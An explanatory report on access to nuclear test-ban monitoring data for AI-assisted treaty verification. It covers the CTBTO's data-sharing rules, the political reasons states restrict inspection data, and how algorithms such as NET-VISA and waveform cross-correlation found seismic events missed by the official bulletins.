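# Access to monitoring and inspection data in AI-assisted treaty verification

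## What verification data are and what can keep a model from using them

In arms control and disarmament, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement comply with it, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Monitoring is the gathering part, and includes using seismometers to detect underground explosions, running cameras in nuclear plants and sending inspectors to sites. Verification also includes deciding what the measurements mean. A good system detects violations early enough for other states to respond, deters states that are considering cheating, and lets compliant states show that they comply.

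Artificial intelligence (AI) could do much of the sifting of monitoring and inspection data. A model can pick faint signals out of seismic noise, go through weeks of camera footage, or compare this month's satellite image of a building with last month's. It needs recordings to analyse and usually older recordings to learn from, and states, treaty organisations and companies control most of them. Models sometimes fail because the data they needed were never recorded, although people tend to blame either secrecy or the model.

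### One explosion, from sensor to judgement

AS059, an automated seismic station, was among the instruments that registered shaking at North Korea's nuclear test site at 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017. It had also detected the five earlier North Korean tests, according to WFDD's *Here's How Big North Korea's Latest Nuclear Test Actually Was*. AS059 belongs to the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network designed to detect the waves and radioactive material that nuclear explosions produce. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the network, and its International Data Centre (IDC) processes the recordings.

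CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) reports that software combined signals from 36 seismic stations into one event with an estimated magnitude of 5.8. Member states got the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later. On 5 September the IDC issued its Reviewed Event Bulletin, the list of events that human analysts have checked. By then 131 seismic stations had contributed detections, along with two hydroacoustic stations, which listen for sound in the sea, and one infrasound station, which records very low-pitched sound in the air. The estimated magnitude was now 6.1, and the analysts had narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres. An on-site inspection under the treaty may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, so the location was precise enough to guide an inspection, although nobody can order one until the treaty enters into force.

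The seismic waves from North Korea's September 2017 test pointed to a man-made explosion but could not show that it was nuclear. To confirm that, the CTBTO needed to detect airborne radioactivity, typically the noble gas xenon seeping out of the ground. Its stations detected some about 55 days after the February 2013 test but none after the 2017 test. Within a few hours of the 2017 explosion, North Korea announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb, which settled the matter for most people, as the *Preface to the Focus Section on North Korea’s September 2017 Nuclear Test* recounts.

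Governments had to decide what the event was. In the CTBTO's same-day statement (2017), its head, Lassina Zerbo, spoke of an "unusual seismic event" and said "If confirmed as a nuclear test". His wording reflected the treaty's rules as well as diplomatic caution. The treaty leaves that decision to member states, and the US commentary on the text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, states that the organisation's staff are "not empowered to recommend or state any conclusions" about a state's compliance. A foreign ministry draws those conclusions, using the bulletin and whatever its own intelligence service has collected.

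### Who holds the data

The CTBTO holds the largest shared collection. Its founding treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, is not in force, but most of its monitoring network is already running. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, 80 that sample the air for radioactivity, 60 infrasound stations and 11 hydroacoustic ones. The host states own and operate the stations. All data, raw and processed, go to all states in the treaty, but outside researchers need a contract with the organisation's virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC).

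The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They do this to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been. The data come from inside a state's plants, and the agency must keep the data confidential.

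Commercial satellite firms such as Planet and Vantor (formerly Maxar) photograph nuclear sites and sell the images to governments, newspapers and private analysts. No arms control treaty requires them to do so. Each firm decides what to sell and on what terms, under licence from its home government. The supply can shrink quickly, as it did for the Middle East in 2026.

States also collect their own data through national technical means, the sensors they use to watch other states. The Federation of American Scientists' text counts reconnaissance satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations among these, along with state-owned and state-operated sensors of the same kinds the IMS uses. During the test-ban negotiations, some states fought to exclude such information because the countries with the best satellites could use it selectively. They failed, and a government may base a request for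 an on-site inspection on data from its national technical means. A government may not jam or blind another state's sensors if they operate within international law. But nothing obliges a government to share sensitive data, so one government may be able to settle a question with spy satellite images that no one else can see.

### Five limits

Either an *access limit* or an *observation limit* can keep a model from determining what happened at a site. With an access limit, the data exist, but a rule, contract or refusal keeps the analyst or model from using them. For instance, a seismologist without a vDEC contract cannot train a model on the CTBTO's archive, although government data centres can. With an observation limit, no sensor recorded a usable signal, so there are no data to share. The missing xenon of 2017 is an example.

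A *label limit* means that too few examples have a known cause to train or test a model. CTBTO's *DPRK Nuclear Tests* covers six explosions, which gives a model very little to learn from about what a seventh, perhaps much smaller, would look like. A *model limit* means that the data are available but the method cannot extract the answer, as when software discards a faint blast as noise and an analyst finds it in the same recording. A *use limit* means that a finding exists but nobody may publish, share or act on it. For example, a CTBTO analyst who is certain that a state has broken the treaty cannot say so in the bulletin.

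One can tell these limits apart by changing either the method or the data and keeping the other fixed. In an invented example, a mining company supplies the times of 100 quarry blasts, and a detector finds 70 of them. A newer detector finds 85 in the same recordings. The data were already good enough to find the extra 15, so the old detector missed them because of a model limit. With added recordings from two more stations, the old detector finds 90. It had missed the additional 20 because it lacked data. If the two stations had been running for years but a contract restricted access to their recordings, this was an access limit; if the stations had to be installed, it was an observation limit. To test for a label limit, one would add confirmed causes instead of recordings, retrain the same model and check whether it improves.

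A use limit shows up in neither comparison, since the answer already exists. One has to read the rules on who may say what.

Both comparisons require known answers, so nobody can score the result where labels are very scarce. If a better method still finds nothing, the data may yet contain information that another method could find. In real cases, several things also usually change at once. Between the first automatic result of September 2017 and the reviewed bulletin, human analysts took over from software and data came in from many more stations. The final estimate was better, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the analysts and how much from the extra stations.

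### Insiders and outsiders

In this report, treaty bodies and governments are insiders, while academics, independent analysts and AI developers are outsiders. Insiders have more data but also more duties, whereas outsiders can usually publish a conclusion as soon as they reach it.

How much outsiders lose by not having the CTBTO's data depends on the event. The 2017 explosion was so large that temporary stations in Austria and Slovakia, about 8,000 kilometres away, recorded it clearly. The University of Vienna's *Nuclear Test of the People's Republic of Korea* (2017) reports that seismologists there had to enlarge the waves of the September 2016 test ninefold to match the new ones. They also took the absence of shear waves as a sign of an explosion. IRIS (2017), an American university consortium that shares seismic data, posted a comparison of the two tests from a seismometer much closer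 to the site. Independent estimates of the bomb's size ran from 120 to 160 kilotons. The CTBTO published its own range of 100 to 600 kilotons, which KGOU called an unusual move for the organisation. Outsiders hardly needed the closed network for an event of that size. A very small event might register only at the nearest stations. A group without the CTBTO's data would then face an access limit, while a group with the data might face only a model limit.

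Access also varies among insiders. A government with reconnaissance satellites can see things that the CTBTO's staff cannot, and an AI developer may have the best model but none of the recordings.

### Why states close the data

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state that complies with an arms control agreement may still withhold the proof, because inspection thorough enough to reveal compliance also reveals things useful to an enemy.

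Their argument starts with two rivals. One could build a new weapon. The other watches and could respond by arming or attacking. Either course is expensive, so both would gain from a deal in which the watched state stays unarmed and the watcher rewards it for that. The deal holds only if cheating does not pay, a condition that Coe and Vaynman write, in slightly simplified notation, as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

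Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the surplus that the deal creates, W − V is what the cheat gains by ending up armed instead of caught and punished, and δ discounts the next round relative to the present one. The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. This includes successful arming, because the owner of a working weapon reveals it to gain bargaining power. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

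These made-up values illustrate the condition: δ is practically 1, S = 10, W − V = 30 and k = 1. If λ is 0.1, monitoring has to catch an unfinished attempt about 11 percent of the time. If λ is 0.2, as for a state with more nuclear expertise, and the other values stay the same, this rises to about 38 percent.

Spies and satellites may reach that level unaided, in which case the watched state need not open anything. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked this way because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Where outside observation falls short, the watched state has to let inspectors in. This raises τ, but it may also improve the watcher's prospects in a fight, because inspectors learn where the guards stand and which stocks are low. Beyond a certain degree of openness, the watcher would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. The watched state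 foresees this and refuses. A deal therefore needs enough openness to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that the watched state is unsafe. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even when both sides would be better off with one. In this model, if openness did not endanger the watched state, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

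How much a state will let inspectors see depends partly on which other secrets the inspection could expose. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office responsible for concealing weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to hide forbidden work, so a search for weapons could also expose his security arrangements. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at such sites. A refusal to share is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Well-designed measurements can also increase how much a state will share. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), experts built radiation detectors that could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

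Coe and Vaynman write about inspections, and data that inspectors have already collected are one step removed. I think the step is short.

Footage from an enrichment plant shows whether anyone moved material, but it may also show how the machines are arranged and who works on them. A state can give the footage to an international body instead of a rival, but this helps only if the body keeps it safe. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspections in Iraq. Each additional party with access to the footage, including an AI model's developer, adds another way for it to leak.

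Other specialists doubt that secrecy is the underlying problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, follows the strategist Colin Gray in arguing that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds it unclear where the political momentum for talks would come from, even before anyone has to balance inspection against security. If they are right, safer ways of sharing data would not remove the largest obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state determined to gain superiority should prefer to do so by agreement, because it costs less. Their argument is sound within their model, but Iraq also fits Gray's view, since it planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended.

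According to the 2019 article, the INF Treaty succeeded because negotiators designed safer inspections and Moscow came to see less military risk in them. Vaynman's later *Enemies in Agreement* adds political upheaval as a factor. When domestic changes make a rival harder to predict, a state that had expected only cheating may risk a deal, provided the monitoring is intrusive. The two accounts are compatible, but the treaty alone cannot show which factor mattered more. The trade-off explains well why a state might restrict access to its data, but it does not establish that this restriction is what stops an analyst in any given case.

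The reason a model failed to find an answer has to be determined case by case, and separately for insiders and outsiders. The same model might have found the answer if someone had made the data available, or a better model might have found it in the data already accessible. Alternatively, the answer may never have been recorded or labelled, or may have been known to people who could not use it.

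## Who may use the test-ban monitoring data

The governments of the 187 states that have signed the test-ban treaty may use everything the International Monitoring System records. Anyone else needs a contract with the CTBTO or has to rely on stations whose host governments publish the recordings.

### From the station to the national data centre

Recordings reach the IDC within seconds over a dedicated network of satellite, mobile and land links. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, each transmission carries a time stamp and a digital signature, so the centre can check that nobody has tampered with it. Of the 170 planned seismic stations, the 50 primary ones transmit continuously and the 120 auxiliary ones send data only when the IDC requests it. Glass (1998) reported in *CTBT Update* that some states asked to route their stations' data through a national centre first, at their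 own expense.

Software in Vienna detects signals from each station separately, then identifies which signals from different stations came from the same event. Member states receive automatic lists one, four and six hours after the event, and the analysts' Reviewed Event Bulletin within about two days. Radioactivity takes longer to detect because the wind has to carry it to a station. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts network traffic at 36 gigabytes a day and the archive's length at about 30 years.

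A government gets its copy of the data through a secure account. Many governments run a National Data Centre for this, often at an earthquake institute or a radiation-monitoring agency, so a seismologist there may have access that a colleague at a nearby university lacks. Access is also of little use without people and computers to analyse the data. Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 states set up or revive a data centre.

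### Why governments get everything and the public does not

Governments get the raw recordings because they have to judge for themselves what happened. According to Glass, developing countries wanted the IDC to give an expert opinion on ambiguous events during the treaty negotiations, since most of them could not analyse the data. The technologically advanced countries insisted that states should interpret the data, and they prevailed. The treaty therefore gives each state "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data". A state may also ask for the techniques the IDC uses to process the data, so a government laboratory can train a model on the whole archive and compare it with the IDC's methods.

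Strictly speaking, the rights to use the monitoring data belong to states parties, and there will be no states parties until the treaty enters into force. The signatories already apply the arrangement, so the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified the treaty, get the same data as states that have ratified it.

The treaty is less clear about public access. Article II obliges each state to treat as confidential any data "that it receives in confidence" from the organisation. Gibbons (2022), in *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System*, cites this as the reason the public generally cannot get IMS data unless the host state releases them. But Article IV bars anyone from interpreting the treaty as restricting the international exchange of data for scientific purposes. Neither article makes an ordinary seismogram confidential, so the signatories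 had to settle the matter by policy. In 1998 they told their working group on verification to draft one policy on public access and another on confidentiality. A decision on access during the preparatory period followed that November and is recorded in CTBTO's *Annex 9, Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998).

A few states, among them India, Pakistan and North Korea, have not signed the treaty, so their governments have no right to the data. In 2019 the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, offered India observer status with access to the recordings. According to Greater Kashmir's *Nuclear test ban body offers India observer status*, he told Indian journalists that the country would gain a lot from data it did not have. NDTV's *Treaty under cloud, nuclear test ban agency asks India to turn observer* reports that a delegation had taken the same offer to India and Pakistan a few years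 earlier. India had earlier objected to the listing of its stations in the treaty, according to South Asian Voices' *Join the CTBT International Monitoring System*. Without observer status, a non-signatory government has only its own sensors and whatever data the public can get.

### What the data policy protects

Outside researchers have been able to sign contracts for IMS data through vDEC since 2011. The contracts are free, but only 28 were active at the end of 2025, with 60 users in 13 countries. By comparison, more than 2,100 people attended the CTBTO's science conference that year.

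The rules come from CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), which the signatories wrote for the narrower case of scientific organisations that the secretariat hires to help develop the monitoring system. The file is dated 2022, but the text comes from the fourteenth session of the Preparatory Commission, the signatories' governing body. The seventh session was in November 1998 and the commission then met three times a year, which puts the fourteenth around 2001. In Oleson's *Beyond the bomb* (2015), the IDC's director, Randy Bell, recalled that states at that time worried that people might use the data for something other than test monitoring. He credited the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami with changing their minds.

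The policy contains no reasons for its limits, but it seems from its exclusions that states wanted above all to keep the handling of suspicious events among governments. Contractors may not have bulletins that incorporate event screening, the step in which the IDC filters out events that look natural. Screening leaves a list of events that might be explosions, and a state on that list could easily take its publication as an accusation. The policy also excludes anything the IDC produces for a specific verification case.

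States also had other activities to protect. The treaty requires precautions to protect information about civil and military facilities, and the sensors pick up more than nuclear tests. Infrasound stations, for instance, detect rockets and aircraft.

### The conditions, one by one

CTBTO's *vDEC* lists the current conditions for access. The applicant must generally be an organisation. Someone with legal responsibility must sign for it, and so must every participating researcher. These conditions suit university departments but exclude freelance programmers. They also prevent the usual kind of open benchmark, where anyone may download a dataset and try to beat the best score, because every contestant would have to sign.

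The CTBTO must approve the project as viable science, and the researchers may use the data only for the purposes in the contract. CTBTO's *For Researchers and Experts* gives improved event detection by machine learning as an example of a suitable purpose. A general-purpose model is harder to fit within these terms. For example, a team that trained a model on whale calls would probably need a new or amended contract to use it on explosions.

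Researchers receive data only for a set period and region, and only as much as the study needs. This is the most serious restriction for anyone who wants to train a model on the whole archive. A model can learn what ordinary background noise looks like from unlabelled recordings, and more years and stations give it more variety to learn from. Storage would not be an obstacle, since the network carries about 13 terabytes a year at the 2025 rate, and 30 years at that rate would come to roughly 400 terabytes. But given the limits on time and region, it would be hard to argue that a study needs everything. The contract also covers only archived data, as Gibbons points out, so an outsider cannot use it to run a detector on live recordings.

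No more than three people per contract may request data, and the CTBTO must know their nationality. A large machine-learning team can still take part, because its other members can join by signing the contract. The 28 active contracts average about two users each, so the cap is probably not what keeps user numbers low. The conditions do not exclude any nationality or specify what the CTBTO does with this information.

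The ban on passing data to third parties makes replication harder. Machine-learning researchers normally check a result by running their own code on the same dataset. Here the first team can publish its code and a list of the stations and times it used, but not the dataset itself. A second team has to apply for its own contract and may not receive the same recordings. If a researcher uploads waveforms to a model that runs on an AI company's servers, the company very likely counts as a third party, unless it has also signed a contract.

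Researchers may publish their results but not the raw data. The older policy is slightly less strict and lets them include as much data in a paper as they need to show the scientific achievement. They must send the secretariat an advance copy, which counts as approved if nobody objects within five working days. These rules may slightly limit how researchers can use the data. They might be able to publish a plot of a few waveforms, but not a downloadable training set.

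Two rules in the policy are missing from the web page. Access ends when the contract does, which makes it difficult to retrain a model as stations change or to answer a critic years later. The policy also excludes screened bulletins, so a contractor cannot use the IDC's own sorting of natural events from possible explosions as training labels. The contractor may still be able to learn from analysts' decisions about which events were real. Those decisions are valuable because analysts reject many of the events that the software forms, including more than 58 percent of those in the dataset behind *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026).

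### Do trained weights count as data?

A trained model stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called weights. Researchers often publish the weights so that others can use or test the model. The policy, which dates from around 2001, and the published vDEC conditions contain no reference to trained models and no rule on whether the weights of a model trained on IMS data count as redistributed data.

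The existing rules can be read as either allowing or forbidding the publication of weights from a model trained on monitoring data. The policy allows researchers to present "information derived therefrom" in scientific publications, and weights are derived from the data in an obvious sense. There is also a precedent for releasing derived material. Hupe et al., in *International Monitoring System infrasound data products*, processed infrasound recordings and published the results openly, partly for users who lack unconstrained access to the recordings. However, models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. If someone could reconstruct a station's recordings from the weights, publishing the weights would come close to publishing the recordings.

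The risk depends on the model. A small classifier that labels an event as an earthquake or an explosion probably retains very little of any one waveform, but a large model built to generate realistic waveforms could retain much more. A team's contract may cover this, since each contract has its own section on access. Without such a clause, a cautious team would have to ask the CTBTO before releasing anything, and some teams may decide not to release their weights.

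### Data without a contract

Tsunami warning centres have the clearest exemption. After the 2004 tsunami killed more than 200,000 people, the signatories agreed to share data for warnings, and the CTBTO has sent it to the centres in near real time since March 2005, according to CTBTO's *Spain signs tsunami warning agreement*. By December 2025, 23 centres in 22 countries had signed up, and CTBTO's *Tsunami early warning* lists 164 seismic and hydroacoustic stations that provide the data. The signatories can evidently open a live feed for a strong enough reason. But the recipients are official bodies in signatory states, and the agreement covers warnings, so it gives an independent AI developer no access.

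Host governments can go much further because they own the stations and may publish the recordings. Geoscience Australia, for example, openly publishes seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound recordings from a network that also meets part of the country's treaty commitments. Gibbons checked all 11 hydroacoustic stations, which are either groups of underwater microphones or seismometers on steep coasts that pick up sound as it comes ashore. Five, on Australian, British and American territory, have been open since 2014. Two of the closed coastal stations have open seismometers almost next to them. The two closed underwater stations have open seismometers near enough to help researchers judge when a signal is worth looking for. Gibbons found no open substitute for the other two stations, at Socorro in Mexico and Flores in Portugal.

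Gibbons wrote 13 lines of code to show how easy open data are to use. The code downloads and plots ten minutes of recordings from Wake Island in the Pacific, starting at the moment of North Korea's 2017 nuclear test. The seismic wave took 7 minutes and 25 seconds to travel about 4,300 kilometres, and it appeared on all six underwater microphones and a nearby seismometer. Free software used the delays between the microphones to calculate a direction, which pointed back to the test site. Anyone could run the same analysis continuously on the open stations, but a researcher would have to apply for a contract even to find out whether a closed station had recorded a signal.

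Open seismic networks unconnected to the treaty provide much of the same information. IRIS, the university consortium, releases most of its recordings without conditions, and *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) used a set from its archive that spans several decades of nuclear explosions. A separate American collection, which Leidos' *WFNE nuclear data repository now open for users’ access* announced in 2023, includes more than 84,000 waveforms from 821 nuclear explosions. Users have to request access, but they do not need to go through the CTBTO.

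Outsiders who want data on known nuclear explosions may do better with sources other than the IMS, because nearly all of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests took place before IMS stations began reporting to Vienna in 2000. The IMS adds long, uniform recordings from places where nobody else has a sensor, plus infrasound and radioactivity measurements. These matter most for a small event that few stations record, such as the disputed one near China's Lop Nur test site in June 2020. A classifier trained only on large historical tests may do badly on such an event, and an outsider would have trouble finding that out.

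### Should the archive be open?

The American Geophysical Union (AGU) and the Seismological Society of America want the broadest reading of the treaty's clause on scientific exchange. AGU's 1999 *Position Statement on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which both societies reaffirmed in 2022, supports open distribution "to all potential users". They regard independent scientists as part of the monitoring effort, alongside the IMS and governments' own sensors, and those scientists need to see the evidence to check a government's claim.

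Supporters also point to discoveries that researchers could not have predicted in a project proposal. Woodward and Hafner (2021), in *The Value of Open Data from Globally Distributed Geophysical Instrumentation Networks*, list landslides, glacial earthquakes and wildfires among the subjects that researchers have studied with open networks built for other purposes. They attribute this breadth to unrestricted, well-documented data. The CTBTO could benefit too. Bell told Oleson that the IDC could use an outsider's algorithm for finding signals in its noise to look for smaller explosions. A vDEC contract allows some of this work, but only for people who already know what they want to look for.

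One argument against open release is that host states could stop sending data. The network depends on 89 hosts, and the CTBTO reports that only 50 have signed an agreement or arrangement on their facilities, of which 42 are in force. With the treaty not in force, a host that disliked seeing its data online could withhold them, and member states would lose them too. Restricting access to some data could therefore serve verification better than releasing them. Access is also one of the few immediate benefits the CTBTO can offer a government that has not signed the treaty, as its approach to India illustrates, and it could no longer offer that benefit if the data were freely available.

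Another objection is that outsiders would misread the data and announce nuclear tests that never happened. This is a fair worry, because a high share of the events in the automatic lists are false. But it supports withholding those lists more than withholding the recordings, and people can already make the same mistake with open seismic data.

Military secrecy is an even weaker reason to keep the data from the public. Coe and Vaynman argued that monitoring can expose a state's weaknesses to its enemies, but the United States, Russia, China and nearly every other government already receive the full set of data. Restricting public access hides the recordings from journalists, companies, most academics and the few governments that have not signed the treaty. That may help a host that worries about embarrassment or about North Korea, but it does not protect the host from its main rivals.

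On balance, the arguments favour opening older seismic and hydroacoustic recordings while leaving the screened bulletins and work on current cases to governments. A delay of a year or so would give states time to deal with a suspicious event first, and researchers would still get most of the data they need to train and compare models. Australia, Britain and the United States already publish data from their hydroacoustic stations without such a delay.

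The CTBTO cannot open the monitoring data by itself. Each host country decides whether to release data from its stations and, as Gibbons warns, can withdraw access at any time. An outsider who builds a detector using the Wake Island recordings depends on the United States government to keep allowing access to them.

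## What better algorithms have found in the same test-ban data

The IDC and the governments it serves already have every recording that reaches Vienna, so limited access doesn't explain the events they miss. Researchers have run newer software on some of those recordings and found many real events missing from the IDC's lists. The number depends on the method and on who decides whether an event was real.

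### From ground motion to bulletin

For each station, the IDC's software compares the average strength of the signal over a short window with the average over a longer one. Suppose the ground has moved by 4 nanometres on average over the past minute and by 12 over the past second. The ratio of the short-term to the long-term average is 3, so a detector with a threshold of 2.5 declares an arrival. The detector ignores the shape of the wave, which makes it robust because it reacts to any sudden rise in energy. Kitov (2026) also counts this as a weakness in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, because signals differ in much more than their energy.

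Many of the stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over a few hundred metres to more than 40 kilometres. Adding up the sensors' recordings with the right delays strengthens a signal relative to the noise, in theory fourfold for 16 sensors and in practice somewhat less. The software then measures when the wave arrived, how strong it was and what direction it came from. It also infers the likely type of wave, such as a P wave (a compression wave, which arrives first) or an S wave (a slower shear wave).

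The next step, matching arrivals from different stations, is called association. A program named Global Association has done this at the IDC since 2001. It goes through a grid of points covering the Earth and groups arrivals that an event at each point could have produced. Most arrivals belong to no event. Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013), in *NET-VISA*, put the share of false arrivals as high as 90 percent. In the week of March 2009 that they studied, the stations produced roughly 120,000 arrivals, from which analysts identified 832 events. The automatic system missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and about half of the events it listed were spurious.

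Human analysts then review the automatic list. They correct arrival times, add arrivals that the software missed, delete false events and search for missing ones. According to Kitov, about 60 percent of the events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin started as entries in the automatic list, and analysts found the rest in other ways. Everything the analysts save goes into a longer list, the Late Event Bulletin. The Reviewed Event Bulletin, which is the one most people cite, keeps only the events that meet certain rules, mainly that at least three primary seismic stations detected them. It can therefore omit real events that the IDC knows about.

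### NET-VISA

NET-VISA replaces the association step and leaves the detector alone. Arora, Russell and Sudderth treated association as a problem in Bayesian statistics, where one starts with expectations about the world and revises them in the light of evidence:

P(events | arrivals) ∝ P(events) × P(arrivals | events)

The first factor on the right is the probability of a set of events before anyone looks at the data. In the model, about 4.6 events occur an hour worldwide on average, mostly where earthquakes have happened before, and events become ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. The second factor is the probability that those events, together with ordinary noise, would produce exactly the arrivals that the stations reported. It depends on travel times, each station's rate of false arrivals, and each station's chance of detecting a wave from an event of a given size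 and distance. The software proposes events, moves them, reassigns arrivals among them, and deletes any event that explains the data worse than noise would.

NET-VISA lowers the probability of a supposed event if a sensitive station close to it detected nothing. Global Association does not use missing detections this way. It also follows fixed rules. For instance, it may use a certain regional S wave only if it has the matching P wave, whereas NET-VISA allows for the chance that the detector missed the P wave.

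Arora and colleagues trained NET-VISA on two and a half months of arrivals from 2009 and tested it on the separate week with 832 events. Working from the same arrivals, Global Association found 69.7 percent of the events and NET-VISA found 88.5 percent, so the number of missed events fell from about 252 to about 96 with no increase in false ones. Both programs found every event that was surrounded by the stations that detected it. The gain was largest when those stations all lay in roughly the same direction from the event, in which case Global Association found 49 percent and NET-VISA 77 percent. NET-VISA had one slight advantage in the comparison, because it could start an event from an auxiliary station's arrival and IDC rules forbade Global Association to do so.

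This test treated the analysts' list as the truth, but the list has gaps, so Arora and colleagues also checked against regional earthquake catalogues, which draw on many more stations. For the continental United States, the regional catalogue had 132 events that week. The IDC's analysts found 4 of them and NET-VISA found 19. Among the 13 events with magnitudes between 3 and 4.5, the analysts found one and NET-VISA found seven, so the IDC's data contained signals from several earthquakes of this size that the analysts had missed. NET-VISA found none of the 23 events below magnitude 2. Their waves had probably faded into the noise before they reached an IMS station, which would make this an observation limit, although the test cannot rule out that another method would have found a few.

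The IDC ran its own evaluation on three months of data from 2012, using the Reviewed Event Bulletin as the ground truth. Of the 7,898 events in the bulletin, Global Association matched 5,921 and NET-VISA matched 6,814. NET-VISA thus missed 45 percent fewer events, a smaller gain than in the original test. Neither program could have matched 340 of the events, because the detector had not picked up enough of their arrivals. Excluding these, NET-VISA missed 55 percent fewer. About half the entries in each automatic list matched nothing in the bulletin. The comparison probably understates NET-VISA's advantage, because the analysts had built most of the bulletin from Global Association's list.

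The IDC was slow to adopt NET-VISA. The project began in 2009, and Arora (2013) reported that the software had been running continuously at the IDC since June 2012. It started producing a regular parallel list only in July 2017, and from January 2018 all the analysts used that list after finishing with the standard one. In a trial before that change, two analysts looked at 116 events NET-VISA had proposed for three days their colleagues had already reviewed. They accepted 42 as real, of which six met the rules for the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that by September 2025 the IDC was adding NET-VISA's events to its standard automatic lists. They were also trying to train the software on five to ten years of data, instead of frequently retraining it on recent weeks, to make its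 results more consistent.

For most of those years the IDC had both the data and a better method, but not enough confidence in new software to change a system that people depend on every day. Outsiders supplied much of the method. Arora worked at a small company, Russell at Berkeley and Sudderth at Brown, and they got their three months of arrivals through vDEC, with CTBTO funding. Giving outsiders access to the data thus helped the IDC overcome a limit in its model.

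One objection to NET-VISA is that it assigns higher probability to events where earthquakes have happened before, while a secret test might take place somewhere quiet. The model reserves one part in a thousand of its probability for an event anywhere on Earth. For a large explosion, the evidence from the stations far outweighs the penalty for an unlikely location. North Korea's 2013 test scored 821.5 on the program's logarithmic scale, including a location term of only −12.7. Weak events have a much smaller margin. One small event north-east of New Zealand, which the program built from arrivals at three stations, scored 16.0 in all, including a location term of −9.9. The same three arrivals would have produced a lower score in a region with no recorded earthquakes.

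### Matching new signals to old ones

NET-VISA can use only the arrivals that the detector passes on. Waveform cross-correlation goes back to the recordings and looks for signals that resemble an earlier one. Two events at nearly the same place send their waves through the same rock to the same station, so the wiggles come out similar even if one event is much smaller. An analyst takes the recording of a known event, the template, and slides it along the new recording. At each moment t the software calculates

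C(t) = Σ x(t + i) m(i) / √[Σ x(t + i)² × Σ m(i)²]

where m is the template, x is the new recording and the sums run over the length of the template. C is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated noise. Because the formula divides by the strength of both signals, only the shape matters.

This is why the method can detect signals weaker than the noise. A signal with a tenth of the noise's amplitude adds only about 1 percent to the energy, which an energy-based detector could never distinguish from ordinary fluctuation. Kitov writes that a template can still pick out such a signal in computer-generated noise, but that the method does worse in real noise, which is less random. The new event also has to be within several kilometres of the old one when the station is near, and within tens of kilometres when it is far away.

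CTBTO staff have tested the method on IMS data for more than a decade, mostly on aftershocks. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) reports an early trial in which cross-correlation produced 71 candidate events that were not in the Reviewed Event Bulletin. An experienced analyst examined 40 of them under the IDC's normal rules and confirmed about 93 percent. The analyst started with the events detected by the most stations, so the confirmation rate for the other 31 might well have been lower. The software also mistook an earthquake some 2,000 kilometres away for an aftershock, because the three stations that recorded it were close together and in line with both the earthquake and the aftershock area.

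Kitov puts the overall gain from cross-correlation at 50 to 70 percent more reviewed events, all of which met the IDC's criteria and would have belonged in the bulletin if the IDC had a procedure for adding them. The plain meaning is that the method adds 50 to 70 events for every 100 in the bulletin. But *Comprehensive recovery of a weak aftershock sequence in the North Atlantic* (Bobrov, Kitov and colleagues, 2017) gives the same range as the share of all valid events that the bulletin misses, which would mean 100 to 233 missing events for every 100 in the bulletin. In that paper, the method roughly doubled the number of events in the North Atlantic, which fits the bottom of the second range. On either reading the bulletin omits many real events, but the data come from selected places and periods with plenty of templates, so one cannot apply the percentage to the whole world.

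The method's reliance on templates also makes it awkward for a test-ban treaty, because a first explosion at a new site would have no template. Moore and Russell (2017), in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, give this inability to find events where none has been recorded before as a reason monitoring organisations have been slow to adopt the method. Another explosion at North Korea's test site, however, would be an ideal target, because five earlier ones left closely matching signals at a station in China. Moore and Russell argue that a single station could be enough to detect the next one.

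Moore and Russell's own program, SIGVISA, tries to get around this by combining the two approaches. It extends NET-VISA to work from the raw recordings and predicts the waves a possible event would produce at every station. Near past events it predicts the waves in detail, and elsewhere it predicts only a simple outline of how a signal rises and fades. In a test on data from the western United States, it found three times as many events as earlier systems and cut the average location error to a quarter. Early results for places without past events were at least as good as those of existing systems. In 2020 the IDC still regarded it as a promising research project.

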